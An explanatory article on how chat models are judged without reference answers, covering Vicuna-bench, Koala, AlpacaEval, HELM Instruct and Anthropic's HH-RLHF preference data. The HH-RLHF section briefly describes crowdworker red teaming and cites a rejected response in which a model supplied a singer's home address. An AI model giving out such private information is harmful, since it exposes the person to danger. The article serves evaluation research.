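# Judging Chat Models Without Reference Answers: Vicuna-bench, Koala, HH-RLHF and Related Tests

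## What is being measured when there is no reference answer?

Many tests of language models come with an answer key, so a program can check the option the model picks or the number it works out. People also ask chat models for things that no key covers, such as a poem, a plan for a trip or advice about a difficult colleague. To test models on these requests, researchers collect examples, have each model respond to them, and ask a person or another language model how good the responses are. The score summarises those opinions, so it depends on how good the model is, and also on which requests the researchers chose, who judged, and what the researchers told the judges to look for.

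### Terms

Zhang, Mai and colleagues introduced *HELM Instruct* (2024), an evaluation from Stanford, with the question "How do you make a good campfire?" A request like this, given to the model under test, is called an *instruction* or prompt, and what the model writes back is its *response*. Cohere's Command-Xlarge-Beta answered in one sentence that the type of wood, the size of the fire and its location all matter, which is true but does not explain how to light a fire.

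A *reference answer* is an answer that somebody has accepted as correct in advance, so that others can check responses against it. "What is the capital of France?" has an obvious one. The campfire question has none, so it is an *unlabelled prompt*, and a *judge*, either a person or a language model, has to read the response and assess it.

Judges usually work in one of two ways. In an *absolute rating*, the judge scores a single response on a fixed scale. Zhang and colleagues used a scale of 1 to 5 for each of five qualities, including helpfulness and conciseness. In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two responses to the same instruction and picks the better one, or sometimes declares a tie. The tested model is often compared with the same model every time, called the *baseline model*. The *win rate* is the share of instructions on which the judge prefers the tested model to the baseline,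 with ties usually counting as half.

Neither comparisons nor ratings are clearly better. A win rate shows which model is ahead but not whether either is good, which is why Zhang and colleagues preferred ratings. But in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) expected ratings to miss small differences between two responses and to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

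### A short chronology

- April 2022: Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described the data now known as HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic collected to train an assistant.
- 30 March 2023: The Vicuna Team (2023) released the chatbot Vicuna-13B and compared it with four others on 80 questions, using GPT-4 as the judge in what they called a "fun and non-scientific evaluation".
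- 3 April 2023: A group at Berkeley announced another chatbot, Koala, which they evaluated on a test set of their own.
- Later in 2023: Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, merged instructions from these three sources and two others into a set of 805, which a simplified version then carried into the automatic leaderboard *AlpacaEval*.
- February 2024: Zhang and colleagues took over AlpacaEval's sources for HELM Instruct, added one more set of prompts, and had people and models rate each response by itself.

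### Why not count shared words?

Researchers in machine translation and summarisation had long had a cheaper method than asking a judge, which was to write a reference and have a program measure how many words the new text shared with it. BLEU, the usual metric for translation, counts short runs of words that also occur in the reference and penalises texts that are too short. ROUGE is the counterpart for summaries. A common variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The precision P is the length of that series divided by the length of the response, and the recall R is the length of the series divided by the length of the reference. The score is 2PR/(P + R), which runs from 0 to 1.

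An example from Zhang and colleagues shows the problem. Someone asks for a weekend activity, the reference suggests sport, and a perfectly good response suggests dinner with friends. Suppose the reference is "You could go for a run in the park" and the response is "You could have dinner with some friends". They share only "You could", which is two of the reference's nine words and two of the response's seven, so the score is 0.25. The nonsensical response "You could go for a run in the oven" shares eight of its nine words with the reference and scores 0.89.

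This happens with real systems too. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared automatic scores with human ratings of replies that several dialogue systems had produced for Twitter conversations and Ubuntu technical-support chats. ROUGE had a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.12 on Twitter and 0.05 on Ubuntu, neither distinguishable from zero. The best overlap score, a version of BLEU, reached 0.36 on Twitter and almost zero on Ubuntu. When the human raters were split into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95. In one of the paper's examples, a speaker proposes going to see a film and the recorded reply declines. A model's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing, which makes sense as a response but gets a BLEU score of 0.

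By 2023 it was widely accepted that ROUGE and BLEU are ineffective for open-ended questions. Zheng and colleagues simply stated this and turned to model judges.

That claim looks too broad in light of later work. In *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), BLEU, a formula from machine translation, came close to matching specialised reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences. The paper used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the responses of two anonymous models. Strong language models wrote up to five references for each prompt, and the response with the higher BLEU score counted as the winner. With five references, BLEU picked the users' favourite 74.2% of the time, compared with about 76% to 78% for two large reward models and 65.1% for always picking the longer response.

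This may differ from the 2016 result because the tasks differ a good deal. Liu and colleagues had one human reply per conversation and short chat messages, to which very different replies can be sensible. Chang and colleagues had several long references and only needed to choose between two responses. Many Arena prompts also have factual content or ask for a particular format. One asks for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The overlap there comes from the language headings and the figure 6.1 billion, which a good response ought to contain.

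The kind of request matters as well. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, measured how often various methods chose the same response as the majority of a group of human annotators, this time with references that people had written:

| Type of request | Random choice | ROUGE | One human annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 46.3% | 52.4% | 62.6% |
| Generation, such as writing a poem | 54.9% | 58.0% | 66.3% |
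| Questions about a supplied passage | 41.1% | 70.3% | 71.9% |

ROUGE judged answers to questions about a passage nearly as well as a person did, but it was little better than chance on brainstorming and creative writing.

That does not fully settle the question, because Chang and colleagues found writing to be one of the areas where BLEU came closest to the reward models. Their references came from language models, though, and Lyu and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed better with people when the references were model-written, which they attribute to models writing like one another. If so, overlap partly measures resemblance to the style of strong models, which Chatbot Arena users may happen to like. Reference quality also matters a great deal. With a single reference from a very small model, BLEU's agreement fell to 60.9%, worse than always choosing the longer response.

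It seems that one reference is a poor guide for judging responses to open requests, but that several good ones can be a decent guide to which of two responses people will prefer. Someone has to produce those references first, though, and they may still be incorrect.

### What AlpacaEval means by "reference"

In *AlpacaEval*, "reference" describes responses from a baseline model, which a newcomer could easily mistake for reference answers. Nobody certified these responses as correct. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* describes a comparison with "reference Davinci003 responses", which text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote to the 805 instructions. The software also has a setting called "reference_outputs", which its developers define as the outputs of "the reference model". Elsewhere in the same documentation, they call that model the baseline.

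The "reference" response on the original AlpacaEval leaderboard is a baseline for comparison, not an answer key. GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3%, meaning that the judge preferred its response to the reference almost every time, which couldn't happen if the references were correct answers. The baseline model, text-davinci-003, has a win rate of exactly 50% because it would be compared with itself. Dubois and colleagues chose it because it was well studied and performed about as well as the models they were training. These are good reasons to choose a baseline, but would be odd reasons to choose an authority. In AlpacaEval 2.0 the developers replaced it with the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo, so the same set of responses can have quite different win rates on the two versions.

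A text can help a model judge as a reference even when it loses as an opponent. Lyu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct as the baseline and also had a human-written response to each instruction. When they entered the human response as a competitor, every model judge strongly preferred the models' responses. When they showed it to the judge as background for comparing two other responses, GPT-4's agreement with human annotators rose from 59.4% to 62.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge's rose from 66.2% to 67.9%, though the smallest judge got slightly worse.

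### Three things that may be missing

When people say that these tests have "no labels" or "no ground truth", they can mean that there is no correct answer, that no human has judged the new response, or that nobody knows what the user wanted. It helps to distinguish these meanings because each problem has a different remedy.

The campfire question has many good answers, but other open-ended test sets include some questions that have one right answer, whether or not the judge sees it. One question in MT-bench, Zheng and colleagues' successor to the Vicuna questions, gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), which is 0. A judge without that answer has to work it out or trust the response, and the Vicuna Team had already noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics. Giving the judge a written solution solves this problem, but that can't be done for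 the campfire question because it has no single right answer.

HH-RLHF contains many human labels, but none for a new model's responses. At each turn of a conversation, a crowdworker saw two responses and chose the more helpful one or, in the part of the data about harm, the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues collected these choices in or before 2022, and each choice compares two particular responses from the models they had then. If a new model answers the same prompt, the old labels don't show how good its answer is, so someone has to judge again for every new model. Dubois and colleagues estimated that crowdworkers would cost $242 per model for their 805 instructions. A team can afford that once, but repeating it is a burden if they want to test a new version every day. Avoiding this is much of the appeal of using a language model as the judge.

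An instruction may not state what the user needs. A question about campfires could come from a scout leader with twelve children or a lone hiker in the rain, who need different advice. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) give the example "Is coffee good for you?", where a cheerful response about antioxidants could be a bad one for someone with high blood pressure. They had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five benchmark datasets, including AlpacaEval. It labeled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as lacking information needed for a response, with some queries in more than one group.

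They then used language models to supply the missing context by generating follow-up questions and answers for each query, about details such as the user's budget for a trip or level of expertise. Human judges compared responses with and without this context. Without it, the judges preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When both the models and the judges had the context, the judges preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%.

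That reversal is limited evidence, because the human comparison used only 100 queries and the two models wrote new responses once they had the context, so the second result partly measures how well each model uses such information. In a third version of the experiment, the models responded without the context and only the judges saw it. Human preferences hardly changed (51% to 41% in Gemini's favor), although the model judges' preference did reverse. Most of the change in human preferences therefore seems to have come from the new responses. Still, two reasonable versions of the same test gave opposite answers about which model was better.

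Bai and colleagues had been more relaxed about the uncertainty when they built HH-RLHF. They told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. They hoped that a large and varied collection of judgments would be worth as much as a smaller one they had checked more carefully.

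## What do the Vicuna and Koala question sets ask?

Most of the questions in both sets ask for advice, explanations or pieces of writing. GPT-4 wrote the questions in Vicuna-bench, while ordinary users wrote the ones in Koala. Both sets were created to test new chatbots that teams with members at Berkeley had built by further training Meta's LLaMA model.

Two items about Hawaii show how much the difference matters. Vicuna-bench includes a request for an engaging blog post about a recent trip there, with cultural experiences and must-see attractions. In Koala, a user wants an essay of 1,000 to 1,250 words about living in Flagstaff, Arizona, and Kaneohe, Hawaii, most likely for a college assignment. The essay should read as if a first-year college student wrote it and include personal anecdotes, quotations from two sources and four citations in MLA style.

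### Vicuna-bench

The Vicuna Team wanted new questions because they thought the existing ones were too easy. Stanford had tested its own chatbot, Alpaca, on instructions from the Self-Instruct collection, and the best chatbots of early 2023 answered these so well that people had trouble telling them apart. The team also worried that published test questions might have been in the models' training data, and that writing a new test by hand would be expensive. So they chose eight categories, prompted GPT-4 to write questions that weaker models would struggle with, and picked ten for each category.

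| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Generic | "How can I improve my time management skills?" |
| Knowledge | How vaccinations work, and what herd immunity is |
| Roleplay | A pirate captain's speech to motivate the crew |
| Common sense | How to tell whether a restaurant is popular with locals or tourists |
| Fermi problems | The number of atoms in a grain of salt |
| Counterfactual | "What if the Suez Canal had never been constructed?" |
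| Coding and mathematics | A program that finds the nth Fibonacci number |
| Writing | An apology to a customer whose order was late |

The published file has nine labels, because it splits coding and mathematics into seven questions of one kind and three of the other.

A tester could check the answers to those ten questions without asking anyone's opinion. If f(x) = 5x³ − 2x + 3, then f(2) is 39. The solution of 3x + 10 = 5(x − 2) is x = 10, and the line from (2, −2) to (10, 4) is 10 units long. The tester could run the seven programs on test cases. The Vicuna Team instead had GPT-4 rate these responses in the same way as the poems and emails.

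The Fermi problems call for a rough estimate of some quantity, with the reasoning laid out step by step. Their answers can be only partly checked. A grain of table salt has roughly a billion billion atoms, so an answer of one million is plainly wrong, but two answers that differ by a factor of three may both be fine.

Every counterfactual question starts with "What if", and every Fermi problem ends with the same two sentences about explaining the reasoning. The longest question in the set has 178 characters, which leaves no room for a document to edit or summarise and hardly any for the user's circumstances. The request for a resignation letter includes no job, employer or reason for leaving. Another request, for a review of a symphony concert, doesn't name the orchestra or the music, so the model has to make up a concert. With a real user, it might do better to ask which concert they went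 to, but in a test with a single response that would probably look like a failure to do the task.

The new questions may also have done little to prevent models from having seen the test material. Their wording was new in March 2023, but there were already many articles about dealing with stress, the differences between Python and JavaScript, and natural selection. A model could answer these questions well by remembering what such articles usually contain. The roleplay and counterfactual questions seem better protected, though the Black Death and the Beatles are also popular subjects for speculation.

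### How Koala's makers chose their queries

Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) wanted a more realistic test than Alpaca's, so for *Koala* they collected 180 queries that real users had posted online. They also used the Alpaca test, which has the same number of queries. They chose their 180 using three filters, each of which changed what the set covers.

To catch queries that Koala might have been trained on, the first filter removed any query with a BLEU score above 20% against any example in Koala's training data. BLEU here measures how closely a query repeats the wording of a training example, by combining the proportions of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four. One Koala query begins "Write a poem about a family sailing vacation in Bora Bora" and ends "in the style of Robert Frost". If the training data had contained "Write a poem about a family dinner in the style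 of Robert Frost", the two would have shared 12 single words, ten pairs, eight triples and six runs of four. That gives a BLEU score of about 56%, so the filter would have removed the query. If the training data had instead contained "In Frost's voice, describe relatives sailing to Bora Bora", the filter would have kept the query, because the two have no run of three words in common, even though this example is much closer to the query in meaning.

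So the filter tends to remove requests in stock phrases, which are presumably among the most common, and keep those with unusual wording. It also checks only for overlap with the data Geng and colleagues used to turn LLaMA into a chatbot, which included about 30,000 ChatGPT conversations shared by users, the 52,000 examples behind Alpaca and about 160,000 rated examples from Anthropic. LLaMA had already been trained on a vast amount of web text, and they couldn't inspect the training data of ChatGPT, one of the models they compared with Koala, so either model could have been trained on a query that passed the filter.

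The other two filters removed queries in languages other than English and queries about coding, because Geng and colleagues didn't think the judges could reliably review the responses to them. The judges were about 100 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

Because of the language filter, Koala can't be used to measure how well a model responds in Spanish or Chinese. The filter didn't exclude non-native English speakers, though. One user writes "Explain me the Finite Elemente Method", and several others make similar mistakes, so the set tests whether a model can handle imperfect English. The filter also let through a long request for an article on decentralised finance that contains both an instruction to reply in French and another to write in English.

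The loss of coding questions is probably the more serious gap, since programming is one of the main uses of chatbots. A few technical questions remain because they can be answered without writing a program. Users ask about "duck typing" in TypeScript, the recommended pattern for games in the Godot engine, and a data model for a tool that tracks software tests, but none of them ask the chatbot to write a function or fix a bug.

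The Vicuna Team kept coding questions because GPT-4 would read the responses, even though they noticed that it was poor at judging them. So in both projects, the choice of judge affected what the test could include.

Consistently removing queries whose answers crowdworkers can't judge would have removed many more. In one remaining query, a 63-year-old man with diabetes and chronic kidney disease lists his test results and four medications, and asks about better treatment and when to switch to insulin. In another, someone asks whether a manager working abroad can still qualify for a particular US immigrant visa. A typical crowdworker could say which response is clearer, but would be no better able to say which is correct than if the responses were Python programs.

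Each test may also suit one chatbot better than another. Geng and colleagues describe Alpaca's test queries as resembling Alpaca's training data, and acknowledge that their own conversational queries resemble Koala's. As one might expect, Koala did about as well as Alpaca on the Alpaca test and better on the Koala test. They argue that conversational queries are also closer to what people will use such models for, which seems reasonable. But people choose which queries to post online, and may leave out dull or embarrassing ones.

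### What the 180 queries contain

Sorting the published queries by kind gives the following counts.

| Kind of query | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Something to write or invent | 51 | The first act of a Shakespearean play about a porcupine who wants to be a seamstress |
| A supplied text to edit, summarise or interpret | 20 | An MRI report to put in layman's terms |
| A request for an explanation, advice, ideas or an opinion | 78 | Things to do in Okinawa in early April |
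| A question with one right answer | 23 | Which language people speak in Argentina |
| A sum or puzzle that lacks something it needs | 8 | Two sisters' budgets, with only the difference between them given |

Another reader would classify some of these questions differently. One user asks for the layers of the TCP/IP model, the standard description of how internet software is organised, and one protocol for each layer. This counts here as having a right answer because the layers are settled, although several protocols would be acceptable for each. A question about what happens in billiards if someone pockets every striped ball on the break has a definite answer only once you know which rules apply. But moving a few questions wouldn't change the overall pattern. The first three rows contain 149 of the 180 questions (83%), and these are open requests that could have many different good responses.

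The 23 questions with one right answer are varied. One is a riddle about racehorses called One One and Two Two that asks how many horses there are (two). Another, apparently from a banking course, is a multiple-choice question about what to call a bank's use of consumer reports to make firm offers of credit (option D, "Prescreening"). One user asks the model to convert a meeting time from Pacific to Taipei time, and another asks it to write "Test". A program could mark most of these with an answer key, but Koala includes only the queries.

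Such questions make up 13% of the Koala set, almost the same share as in Vicuna-bench (ten out of 80, or 12.5%). Those in Vicuna-bench are textbook mathematics and programming, while the Koala ones are mostly trivia, terminology and small tests of common sense, such as where an apple is after someone has carried away the plate on top of it.

The eight faulty sums and puzzles reflect the fact that real users wrote the queries. One asks for the total spent in a music shop but leaves out how many pairs of sneakers the customer bought. A good response would point out what is missing. GPT-4 would probably not have written such a question for a benchmark, and if it had, the Vicuna Team might have thrown it out.

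About two dozen queries also contain copying errors. Thirteen begin with a pair of numbers joined to the first word, as in "2 / 2Create" and "7 / 7Write". The numbers are probably the counter that ChatGPT's website displays beside a message after the user has edited it. If so, the "7 / 7" query, which requests a patent application for digital tax certificates, was the user's seventh attempt. Another query starts "6Rephrase". At least nine contain the HTML code for a line break. In the MRI report, "left" appears twice as "le", which happens when software fails to copy the joined letters "ft".

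Most of this is harmless, since a model can easily ignore a stray number. But a model could occasionally take "2 / 2" to mean that it has received the second of two messages and ask for the first. A judge who doesn't know about the counter might find that request either thoughtful or bizarre.

### Self-Instruct and Open Assistant

Researchers wrote the 252 instructions in the Self-Instruct test set by hand, with everyday applications in mind. The tasks include writing a LinkedIn post to announce a new job, a short Twitter biography for an architect called Jane, and a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews.

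Many instructions state a general task and give the particular case separately, as with "Give a brief description of the book that you are given", followed by "Matilda". This makes the task easy to reuse with other books, but people don't usually talk to a chatbot like that. Other instructions are for things a model without internet access can't do, such as choosing Spotify playlists for a mood and linking to them.

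A few questions look like mistakes. In one, the model must estimate "the average summary" for a data entry clerk in the United States, presumably meaning salary. In another, it must prove that every positive integer, and every number that satisfies x + 3 > 4, is greater than both 0 and 12. This is false because 1 is a positive integer and isn't greater than 12.

Open Assistant was a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, and its contributors wrote prompts for the model to learn from. The prompts range from "what is the color of mars" to a request to implement Timsort, a sorting algorithm, in the proof language Lean 4. Some contributors were clearly trying to trick the model. One asked which of several elbows is the most wet and gave a kilogram of feathers as the first option. Another asked the model whether it is as capable as ChatGPT. Unlike Koala's, the Open Assistant prompts include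 programming, and a few have a definite answer, such as whether (AB)ᵀ equals AᵀBᵀ or BᵀAᵀ for two matrices (it equals BᵀAᵀ).

### How five sets became 805 instructions

Dubois and colleagues wanted a test that resembled what people typed into the Alpaca Demo, a website where anyone could try Alpaca. They couldn't publish their records of those conversations, for privacy reasons and because the site's terms of use didn't allow it, so they used the records as a guide for combining sets that were already public. For comparison, they picked 200 instructions from the records by hand, leaving out any that contained personal information, were toxic or unsafe, or referred to the chatbot itself.

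| Set | Who wrote the requests | Number used | Share of the 805 | Turns | Language | Topics left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | Researchers | 252 | 31% | One | English | None stated |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 188 | 23% | One | English | None stated |
| Koala | Users who posted online | 156 of 180 | 19% | One | English | Coding |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | Crowdworkers | 129 | 16% | One | English | Attempts to get harmful responses |
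| Vicuna-bench | GPT-4 | 80 | 10% | One | English | Work on a supplied text |

All 805 prompts are single requests, so the combined set doesn't test whether a model remembers what the user said earlier or can correct itself when the user objects.

The shares matter because every instruction counts equally towards the win rate. If a model's win rate rises by ten points on the Self-Instruct items and stays the same everywhere else, its total rises by 3.1 points. The same improvement on the Vicuna questions adds only one point. The Self-Instruct set, which the Vicuna Team had rejected as too easy, therefore has the most influence on the total. *AlpacaEval* later partly supported their complaint. Its developers tested how well 80 instructions from each of the five sources separated models of different quality, and the Self-Instruct group did worst. They didn't know why, and although they suggested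 it could be removed, they left it in.

The developers made two other changes when they turned the AlpacaFarm set into AlpacaEval. About a quarter of the 805 instructions, all from Self-Instruct, had the task and the particular case in separate fields. Only some models had been trained on examples split this way, so the developers merged the two fields to make the comparison fairer. They also raised the limit on response length from 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2,000 and generated new baseline responses without the old limit. As a result, AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval scores aren't comparable, even though the questions are nearly identical.

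### The missing Koala queries

Dubois and colleagues use only 156 of Koala's 180 queries and give no reason in the main text of their paper. The numbering of the combined set suggests that they dropped the longest ones. Most of the Koala queries in that set are in their original order, so the numbering shows roughly where one is missing. For example, the original has five queries between one about becoming a factory manager and one about the fuel cost of a 14-mile journey, but the combined set has room for only four. Four of the original five are one-line requests, and the other is a slide-by-slide script about resisting food cravings, which is well over 1,000 characters long.

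The same pattern holds for the rest of the list. By a rough count, 24 of the 180 queries are longer than 1,000 characters, which matches the number missing. Queries don't seem to have been excluded for containing stray characters left over from copying. The porcupine play began with "2 / 2" in Koala, but it appears in the combined set without those characters and in a later position, so somebody evidently removed them and put the query back.

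There may have been a practical reason for leaving out long queries. The Vicuna Team says Alpaca was trained on at most 512 tokens of text at a time, and Dubois and colleagues were working with closely related models whose responses alone could take up 300 tokens, so a query of several thousand characters wouldn't have fitted. There can't have been a strict 1,000-character limit for every source, however, because EvalScope, a toolkit for running such tests, lists the longest of the 805 instructions at 1,917 characters and the average at 165.

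If AlpacaEval left out Koala queries because of their length, it mainly lost tasks in which the user supplies a text to edit, summarise or interpret. About 16 of the 20 such queries in Koala are among the 24 longest. They include the MRI report, a cover letter to Ikea, a messy list of software changes to be turned into a professional changelog, and a newspaper article of around 2,000 words on Northern Irish slang to be cut to 500. Self-Instruct makes up for this a little with short passages, such as a recording contract from which the model has to extract the names of the parties. But AlpacaEval rarely tests whether a model can read a long document and do something useful with it.

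## What is HH-RLHF, and how did training data become a test?

HH-RLHF stands for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback". Vicuna-bench and Koala were tests from the start, but Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, a set of human choices between pairs of responses, as training data. Other researchers later began using it to test chatbots, in several ways that measure quite different things.

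### How Anthropic collected the choices

Bai and colleagues wanted to train a *reward model* (they call it a preference model), whose scores predict which of two responses people will prefer. They could then train an assistant to write responses that score highly. To train the reward model, they needed many examples of people preferring one response to another.

At each turn, crowdworkers picked one of two responses from a language model and continued the conversation from the chosen response. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers also rated the strength of each preference, and Bai and colleagues threw out the comparisons with the weakest preferences, so the data contain no ties.

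For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with anything a model could do in text and picked the more helpful response. For the harmlessness data, they did *red teaming*, which means trying to make a model misbehave. They asked for help with tasks like planning a bank robbery, or tried to provoke toxic language, and picked the more harmful response. Helpful conversations therefore tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming conversations got worse. Bai and colleagues had workers pick the more harmful response so that they could fully exploit the model's weaknesses, but came to believe that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to have workers pick the better response instead.

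Each pair in the files Anthropic published has one text marked "chosen" and one marked "rejected". These labels are confusing in the harmlessness half, where "chosen" means the less harmful response, the one the worker didn't pick.

The data came in three tranches, as Anthropic's models improved:

| Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
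| A model with 52 billion parameters, before any training on these choices | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with an early reward model picking the best of several responses (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Assistants trained on the earlier choices and updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

The comparisons total 162,000, and 73% of them are about helpfulness. The published version is slightly larger, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. Almost all the harmlessness data came from the weakest model.

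Most of the workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and the rest from Upwork, a website for freelancers. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. If that share held for the whole collection, they averaged about 6,500 comparisons each. Bai and colleagues decided whom to keep by reading their conversations for sophistication and variety. They didn't check whether the workers' choices were sound, because they guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well.

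### Why the labels can't score a new model

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) gives an example in which a worker asked for help with an outdoor running routine. The "chosen" response was "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the rejected one was "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" If a new model responds with an eight-week training plan, the label doesn't help judge that plan. It doesn't even show that the "chosen" response was good, since the worker had only two to pick from.

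Anthropic's researchers compared versions of their assistant without using the labels this way. They had workers chat with two models at once and choose between new responses, then converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess.

### Testing reward models

The labels are better suited to testing a reward model, which is trained to predict them. Bai and colleagues set aside 5% of their data for this. The reward model scores both responses in each held-out pair, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the "chosen" response higher.

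Accuracy counts every pair equally, but the size of the score difference determines the model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the "chosen" response. If that response scores d points more than the rejected one, the estimate is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their score differences for each pair. For the two questions about running, d was 0.0027, which gives a probability of 50.1%, close to chance. In another pair, a worker had asked for a singer's home address. The "chosen" response refused and the rejected one supplied an address. There d was 9.16, which gives 99.99%.

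Researchers still use HH-RLHF this way. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) includes experiments on 2,312 of its pairs. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Song, Watson and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on the labels, and it correctly predicted about 68% of the held-out ones.

Such a figure shows how well a model predicts the workers' choices, not how well it writes. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) confuses the two by defining "win rate" as the share of test prompts on which the model correctly distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. A reader who knows the term's usual meaning would think the model's own responses had won that share of comparisons.

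### Comparing new responses with the "chosen" ones

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a popular method for training a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. To test the chat model itself, DPO's developers had it respond to HH-RLHF test prompts that consisted of a single user message. They then showed GPT-4 the new response and the "chosen" one in random order, and had it pick the more helpful one.

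The human label only decides which of the two old responses becomes the opponent. A win rate of 50% means that GPT-4 picks the new model's responses about as often as it picks the ones that a single worker preferred from pairs written by Anthropic's models of 2022 or earlier.

This measure was still in use in April 2026, when *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) gave the following results for a model with 2.8 billion parameters:

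| Training method | Win rate against "chosen" |
|---|---|
| Imitating the "chosen" responses | 46.2% |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 45.5% |
| Best-of-N, which keeps the response that a reward model scores highest | 49.0% |
| DPO | 51.5% |
| Value gradient flow, the new method | 59.0% |

A model that perfectly imitates the "chosen" responses should win about half the time, so 46.2% is plausible for a small model that imitates them fairly well. The new method seems to be ahead of the others, but its 59% is modest in absolute terms because the "chosen" responses are old and may well be short, evasive or wrong. It is also unclear whether the outputs were compared with those responses, since the text beside these results describes a comparison with the model before this training.

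Other recent papers take their prompts from HH-RLHF but compare models against different responses. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) tests models on 400 held-out prompts, usually against the original chat version of the same model. This comparison is more demanding if the chat version is recent, and it does not use the old responses.

Papers also differ in how they handle cases where the judge's verdict changes after the two responses swap places. *Inverse RL* leaves these cases out of the win rate. *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (2026), which uses 500 test prompts and a Qwen model as the judge, counts them as ties. Suppose a model wins 200 of 500 comparisons in both orders, loses 100 in both, and gets a different verdict in each order on the other 200. The win rate is 67% if those 200 are left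 out and 60% if each counts as half a win. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) instead uses a "win-score", calculated by subtracting losses from wins, dividing by the number of comparisons, and adding 1. The score ranges from 0 to 2 and would be 1.2 in this example.

Even the question put to the judge varies. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) asks GPT-4 which response is more helpful, while *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) asks its judge which is "more helpful and harmless". This difference could easily change the result for red-teaming prompts, because a judge that considers only helpfulness has some reason to prefer the response that gives out the singer's address.

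The mixture of prompts can change too. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes HH-RLHF as "a standard benchmark for alignment research". It removes examples of more than 512 tokens, which leaves 1,878 helpfulness examples and 1,927 harmlessness examples for testing. Harmlessness therefore makes up about half of its test data, but only about a quarter of the original collection. Because of these differences, you can't usefully compare HH-RLHF win rates from different papers, though comparisons within a paper are much safer.

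### Keeping only the prompts

The 129 Anthropic prompts in AlpacaEval come from the test portion of the helpfulness data, but Dubois and colleagues used neither the labels nor the old responses. AlpacaEval uses the prompts to compare a new model with the benchmark's usual baseline model on the kinds of requests Anthropic's crowdworkers made.

Zhang and colleagues also discarded the labels for HELM Instruct and kept only the first message from each conversation. Two of their seven sources are Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. They sampled 100 items from any source with more than 100. Each source counts equally towards the average, so Anthropic's prompts determine two sevenths of it (29%), compared with 16% in AlpacaEval.

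Using only the first message of each conversation keeps an old Anthropic model's replies out of the test. Later messages respond to those replies, so a new model would have to continue as if it had written them. In a red-teaming conversation, they would also be the replies the worker had found most harmful. However, the test leaves out most of each conversation, and it may miss the harmful part if the worker began with small talk and only later asked for something dangerous.

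Some developers now treat the training data in the same way. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, uses 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts and scores new responses to them with a modern reward model. It used the old responses and labels only in a preliminary analysis, where the "chosen" responses scored −4.23 on average and the rejected ones −8.41. So the labels contain information about quality, although the developers preferred not to train on them.

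### How much do the defects matter?

HH-RLHF has several well-documented defects, and some that ruin one use are harmless to another. Roughly, they matter as follows:

| Defect | Reward-model accuracy | Win rate against "chosen" | 129 prompts in AlpacaEval | First messages in HELM Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many labels are doubtful | A lot | A little | Not at all | Not at all |
| Workers didn't check facts | A lot | Somewhat | Not at all | Not at all |
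| About 20 people supplied most of the data | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Most "chosen" responses to red teaming are bad | A lot | A lot, if the test includes them | Not at all | Not at all |
| Workers had no definition of harm | Somewhat | Somewhat, if the test includes red teaming | Not at all | Somewhat |

#### Doubtful labels

Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 test examples, and the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was this low even though the weakest preferences had already been removed. Wang and colleagues cite about 73% agreement among the people who labelled similar data for OpenAI. However, the sample was small enough that the true figure for Bai and colleagues' comparison could be five points higher or lower. They also suspected that the sample was unusually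 difficult, because their reward models did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

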